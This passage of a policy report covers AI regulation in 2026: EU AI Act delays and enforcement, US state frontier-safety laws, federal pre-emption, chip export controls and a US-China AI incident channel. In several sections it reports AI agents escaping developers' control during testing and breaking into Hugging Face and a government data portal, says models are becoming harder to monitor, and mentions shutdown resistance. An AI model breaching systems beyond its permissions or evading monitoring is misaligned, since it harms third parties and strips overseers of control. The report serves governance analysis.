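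The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act's text, and set a deadline of April 2025. Work therefore began on requirements that could still change. The standards bodies also work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow. Existing international standards were of limited use to them, because those standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

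The standards were not ready by their deadline, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that were to supervise high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these systems. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than fixed final dates. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, so they kept only the fixed dates. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after talks failed on 29 April, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

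The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

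The case for the delay is mostly practical. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, pay for it, and perhaps pay again when the standards appeared. The preamble to the European Union's amending law adds that authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same duty differently. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft when the amendment came out. Some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce the duties.

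However, people harmed by an unreliable hiring or credit system in 2027 will have to rely on older laws, such as data protection and discrimination law. Some products will also remain exempt after the delay ends. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to bring exempt systems to market.

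Besides changing the timing, the amendment replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, and it moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the separate law on machines. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery change to lobbying by the German chancellor and others, and calls the whole deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation.

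Some delay seems justified, because duties that nobody can interpret or enforce protect few people. The exemption for systems already on sale is harder to defend on those grounds, since a provider could make an old system comply once the standards exist. The fixed dates also do not ensure that the standards will be ready in time, because the law only urges the Commission to meet them. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

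### Sanctions

The Commission can use increasingly severe powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model and require the provider to give it access. It can then order the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

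The Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses information or access, or ignores an order. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the ceiling as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

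A fine of 3% equals about eleven days of revenue, which a large developer could survive. Losing access to the European market might cost it much more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single penalty.

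Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules from October 2026 that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

Enforcement may be limited more by staff than by time. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, which should help because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies.

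### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August.

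One set of questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the office. These companies had apparently neglected their duty to publish the summaries for a year, and could now be fined for failing to meet it.

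In October the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacking incidents involving their models, and in November it sent further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

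The newest step is still only a plan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission intended to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or restricted such a model under the Act.

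A case against the two companies would test a weak point in the Act's design. Its duties generally apply to models on the market, and it exempts research and testing before release. These accidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

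That reading is convenient for the Commission, but it would make a company's duties begin only after its precautions had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the escapes reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. This seems stronger, because the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to address dangers from a model's development as well as its use. The argument works best for models that the company has also released. The exemption is a serious obstacle to applying it to unreleased models, and the EU's courts may have to decide how broadly the exemption applies.

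Outside groups want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission's leaders, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. In a later open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups asked for the full range of enforcement measures, including fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example on the computation used in training.

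The Commission also has political reasons for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most leading AI developers are American, so almost any serious penalty under the AI Act risks the same response.

### Dates

| Date | General-purpose models | Stand-alone high-risk systems | High-risk systems in products |
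|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | April 2021 | April 2021 | April 2021 |
| Start of drafting or talks | February 2020 (white paper) | February 2020 (white paper) | February 2020 (white paper) |
| Adoption | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| First day of enforceability | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
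| First enforcement action | None; information requests since August 2026 | None | None |

The lead time for general-purpose models is about five years and three months, or three years and eight months if counted from December 2022, when EU governments added rules for such models to their joint position. For high-risk systems, it will be at least six years and seven months, or seven years and three months if they are part of a product. The law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

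## State AI laws in the United States and the missing federal statute

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. Congress has not enacted a law on the safety of frontier models, but three states have: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Their laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

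### Three laws on one pattern

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, among other duties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict and relies mostly on disclosure. He introduced it on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

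SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also have annual revenues above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not address harms such as bias in a hiring program. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

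New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's law, but an amendment brought the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed the final, amended text on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the main changes. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois then borrowed from both states for SB 315 but added a yearly outside audit, which neither of them requires.

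| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework, updated yearly; a report on each new model; audit results |
| What they report to the state | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company | Critical incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use |
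| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In Illinois, developers send their reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In New York, they send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York can update some details without passing another law.

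### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue for a penalty if the developer departs from the framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The legislature didn't have to decide which tests are adequate, because it attached a fine to breaking promises that companies were already making.

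The law's weakness is that companies still write their own promises and may change them, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. It may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to breach than precise ones. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading companies, while the EU can fine a provider 3% of its turnover.

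Enforcing these laws also requires detecting breaches. In California, a developer's report on a new model must describe the role of outside evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An earlier draft of the law, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final version left them out. Illinois has revived the audit requirement, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

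Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois auditors check compliance. The auditors can show that a company did what it promised, but a company that kept a weak promise would still pass. Their independence also matters because the developer hires them. California took up outside checking again in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In their 2025 drafts, SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct.

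California has used much older law against a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues in part that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A voluntary promise can therefore have legal consequences without an AI statute if a court finds that it misled people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

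IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Bonta also wants the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could hurt it far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

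### The fight over pre-emption

Opponents of state AI laws have tried since 2025 to have the federal government override them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A Senate version tied the restriction to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

President Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments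 on a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override conflicting state AI laws.

None of these steps repeals a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, but an executive order can't do so by itself, and an agency can do so only with powers from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

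Pressure may still work where legal authority is lacking. Colorado passed a broader AI Act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a version based on notices to consumers, which EPIC said removed many important testing requirements. The lawsuits probably don't fully explain the change, since Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original Act when he signed it.

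The argument for pre-emption is mostly about cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". At a panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said small firms suffer most and may withdraw from some states. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, give a different reason for national action: AI is now central to national security and foreign relations, which are federal responsibilities.

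The states' defenders reply that Congress has offered nothing to replace the laws it would remove. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and let the states keep handling deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

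The complaint that state laws form a patchwork seems weak for frontier safety laws. These laws exempt small firms from the main duties, and the three states copied each other so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. A developer may have to report the same incident to three states on two different deadlines, but that inconvenience hardly justifies having no rule. If Congress overrode these laws without passing duties of its own, only voluntary promises such as the White House Accord would remain. The complaint is more persuasive for consumer laws, which cover thousands of firms and contradict each other.

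The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the three subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would not change generally applicable law, so a suit like Bonta's could probably still go ahead. Fiefia objected to a provision that would bind states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

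On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Courts or an agency would have to decide what "more protective" means. It is unclear, for instance, whether a brief incident report after 72 hours protects people better than a thorough one after 15 days. Her version has better prospects in the new Congress because the Democrats take over both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but the president could veto it.

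California may go further before Congress acts. Newsom has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, put evaluators inside the major companies, and cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls these proposals much stronger than anything a government has proposed before. They are still only recommendations to a legislature that was due to return on 7 December 2026, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them.

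### A ban or a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that a new cabinet-level agency would enforce it. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

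Sanders had already introduced a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) to halt data centre construction until Congress passes AI safety legislation. He argues that compulsion is needed because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that August, but he is right that nothing obliged it to.

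It is hard to define what the ban covers. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises this problem for proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. It is unclear whether a coding agent that tidies up a training program would count, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. A ban on systems that surpass human intelligence is similarly hard to define, and a criminal law needs an especially clear line. Developers also can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

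Anthropic's chief executive proposes to slow development down instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Frontier companies would assess the risks of a new model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
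- A government agency or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cyber attack, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risks.
- Outside evaluators would work within each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
- A company could not use a much more capable model to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. An agency could extend the period.
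- An agency would set capability thresholds, and could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period would delay the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. A company could still release the model to customers while it waited, so sales would not be delayed. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh. The power to block releases comes from the testing rules, and a block has no fixed length.

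Anthropic supported all three state laws, but Amodei soon wanted more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that by June 2026 he was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and comparing the testing he wanted to aircraft inspection. He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

Critics attack the plan from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Casar's response that AI too powerful for humans to control has to be banned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says even the best practice that Anthropic hopes rivals will copy is woefully inadequate. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, claims that people with ties to Anthropic would end up running the audits and holding back its competitors. It offers little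 evidence that the plan is designed to do this, but the field of AI evaluation is small and closely connected, so any licensing scheme would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The plan's biggest gap is that Amodei suggests no values for his capability thresholds, and the effect of the fifth principle depends almost entirely on them.

### What a regulator would need

An agency that can block a model needs to see it early. Most reports required by the state laws arrive after a company has made its decisions, so they would be of little use for stopping a training run. Embedded evaluators would solve much of this problem if they could examine internal models and talk to staff without asking permission each time.

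The agency also needs enough experts to decide quickly. If six developers each began using a much more capable model internally three times a year, and each review took 60 to 90 days, the agency would have three or four reviews under way at a time, each covering several kinds of danger. The EU's evaluation unit started with 36 people and can't block a model before release. Specialists can usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

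The existing British and American institutes are a base to build on, although their governments created them to test models, not to license them. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. Congress allowed the American institute, now a centre within the Commerce Department, up to $10 million for 2024. Both have depended on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and neither could block a release because of its own test results. New York has found a steadier source of money. Large developers pay part of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

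Finally, a company needs a way to contest an order, preferably a fast one, and the public needs the order to stay in force in the meantime. The federal government had no settled procedure in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat this as a stopgap that relies on a law written for another purpose, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which could presumably pay market salaries but would depend on the industry it regulates.

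### Dates

| Date | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal ban (Sanders and Casar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | 7 January 2025 | March 2025 | Not known | September 2026 |
| Start of drafting or talks | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Adoption | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | None |
| Entry into force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None |
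| First day of enforceability | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | None |
| First enforcement action | None known; the suit against OpenAI relies on older laws | None | None | None |

California's lead time was just under twelve months, or almost two years if counted from SB 1047. New York's will be about 22 months.

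## Chip export controls and the US–China channel for AI incidents

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but since October 2022 the federal government has restricted other countries' access to the chips used to train them. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which already let the Commerce Department require licences for goods that matter to national security. The restrictions mainly target China and are the closest thing so far to an AI embargo, although Chinese companies can still buy weaker chips and, with a licence, some stronger ones.

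### How the controls work

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence, which the Commerce Department normally refuses for the most powerful chips. Whether a chip is controlled depends on its performance, measured mainly by multiplying the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip in 2022, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the October 2022 rule's limit of 4,800.

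That rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was an A100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is the same score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 2,368 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Engineers can design chips to stay just within any published limit, and the department took a year to respond to the first chip designed that way.

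The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, so controls on American-made goods alone would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in factories that depend on American equipment, as nearly all advanced chip factories do. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if the customer designed it.

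The third part of the system covers the machines that make chips, and for this the United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China. Both countries agreed to wider controls in a deal with Washington in January 2023. Japan's took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, almost a year after the American rule, and the delay gave Chinese factories time to stock up.

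*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment passes through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities.

### From refusal to conditional sales

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to solve the third-country problem with a worldwide licensing rule. The rule left eighteen close allies almost unrestricted, capped the computing power most other countries could import, and kept the near-total ban on exports to China and other states under American arms embargoes. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

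Policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and in July it promised to grant them. In August it agreed with Nvidia to take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. A January 2026 rule set the conditions, including testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers.

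In late 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on who owns the data centre, so the rule's effect will partly depend on how carefully American cloud companies check their customers.

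Administration officials disagree about how strict the export controls should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump wants to sell only older chips. He has suggested that China could have Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

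### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and the gap between models

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This is good evidence that smuggling went beyond a few small shipments, but the range is too wide to show much about how smuggling helped the leading Chinese developers, who need large numbers of chips in one place.

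Court cases give firmer but much smaller figures. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, and the figure covers only people who were caught. A year later, two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a closed hearing about alleged chip diversion. He denied that the company had diverted banned chips to Asia, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026).

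Estimates of China's own production also vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. Kessler was defending his own department's policy, and Bloomberg's figure is for planned production, not actual output. If Kessler's figure and Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate are both roughly right, smuggling gave China a supply comparable to Huawei's production, so enforcement matters nearly as much as the rules.

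Huawei got some of its chips because the foreign direct product rule failed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC by ordering them through other companies. The rule could not stop the orders because TSMC did not know who the real customer was.

Chinese companies ordered few H200s in 2026. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". Low orders therefore don't show that China has enough chips, since a government that expects to be cut off again may prefer worse chips whose supply it controls.

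The controls matter most for their effect on Chinese models. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that these models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. It is unclear how much of that gap the controls caused. American companies started earlier and spend more, so they might have led anyway, but the gap might also have closed without the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous in early 2025 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits, so those models are weak evidence about the effect of the tighter rules that followed.

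DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave better evidence that the controls hurt when he said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. He is only one source, but he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. The controls probably slow Chinese developers, though nobody has measured the delay well. A delay of some months might be valuable if somebody used it to make AI safer, but the controls don't require this.

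### Why an embargo is quick

On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. The public rule followed on 7 October, and its last parts took effect two weeks later. In November 2026 the data centre rule took effect three days after its announcement. The department had powers from Congress and did not need the consent of the companies or countries affected. Negotiation took time only where another government controlled the supply, as with the Dutch and Japanese machines.

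The controls could be issued quickly because nobody had to negotiate the text, but this also allowed them to go ahead without agreement on their purpose. In 2022 the Commerce Department justified them by citing China's military use of AI and surveillance of its own people. Weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In 2026 Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, while Trump worried that a complete ban would push China to make its own chips.

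If the export controls are meant to prevent military use, China could in principle resolve that concern by proving that its data centres are civilian, but if they are meant to preserve a permanent US lead, nothing China does will be enough. The rules set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted.

The controls also place no matching limit on American developers. China answered with its own embargo in December 2024, a day after the United States widened its chip controls, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The minerals are still subject to general licensing requirements,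 and exporters still may not supply them to the American military. Each country can now hurt the other's industry at short notice, which may restrain both but does not directly improve AI safety.

### The incident channel

The two governments began talking about AI risks while these restrictions were in force. Fudan University traces the official talks to the two presidents' November 2023 meeting in San Francisco. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in the early talks, and the National Security Council and State Department led the US side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold a new intergovernmental dialogue.

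The dialogue's first round took place that September within the trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, so the officials bargaining over tariffs were now also discussing AI accidents. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

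Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of the agreement. Both accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". It claimed that both sides had agreed on the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

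The missing definitions matter more than the difference in vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The published wording does not oblige either state to report anything.

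The summer's accidents show why a channel could still be useful. OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government data portal as well as Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if such agents entered Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A call within hours might prevent retaliation if the other side believed the explanation.

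The government must learn of an accident early enough to call the other country in time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably employ technical staff for the job. The United States has only part of such a system, in the reporting laws of three states. An alert also reveals something about the sender's models and weaknesses. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect that information.

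Other experts want to start with the clearest cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

### What happened in November

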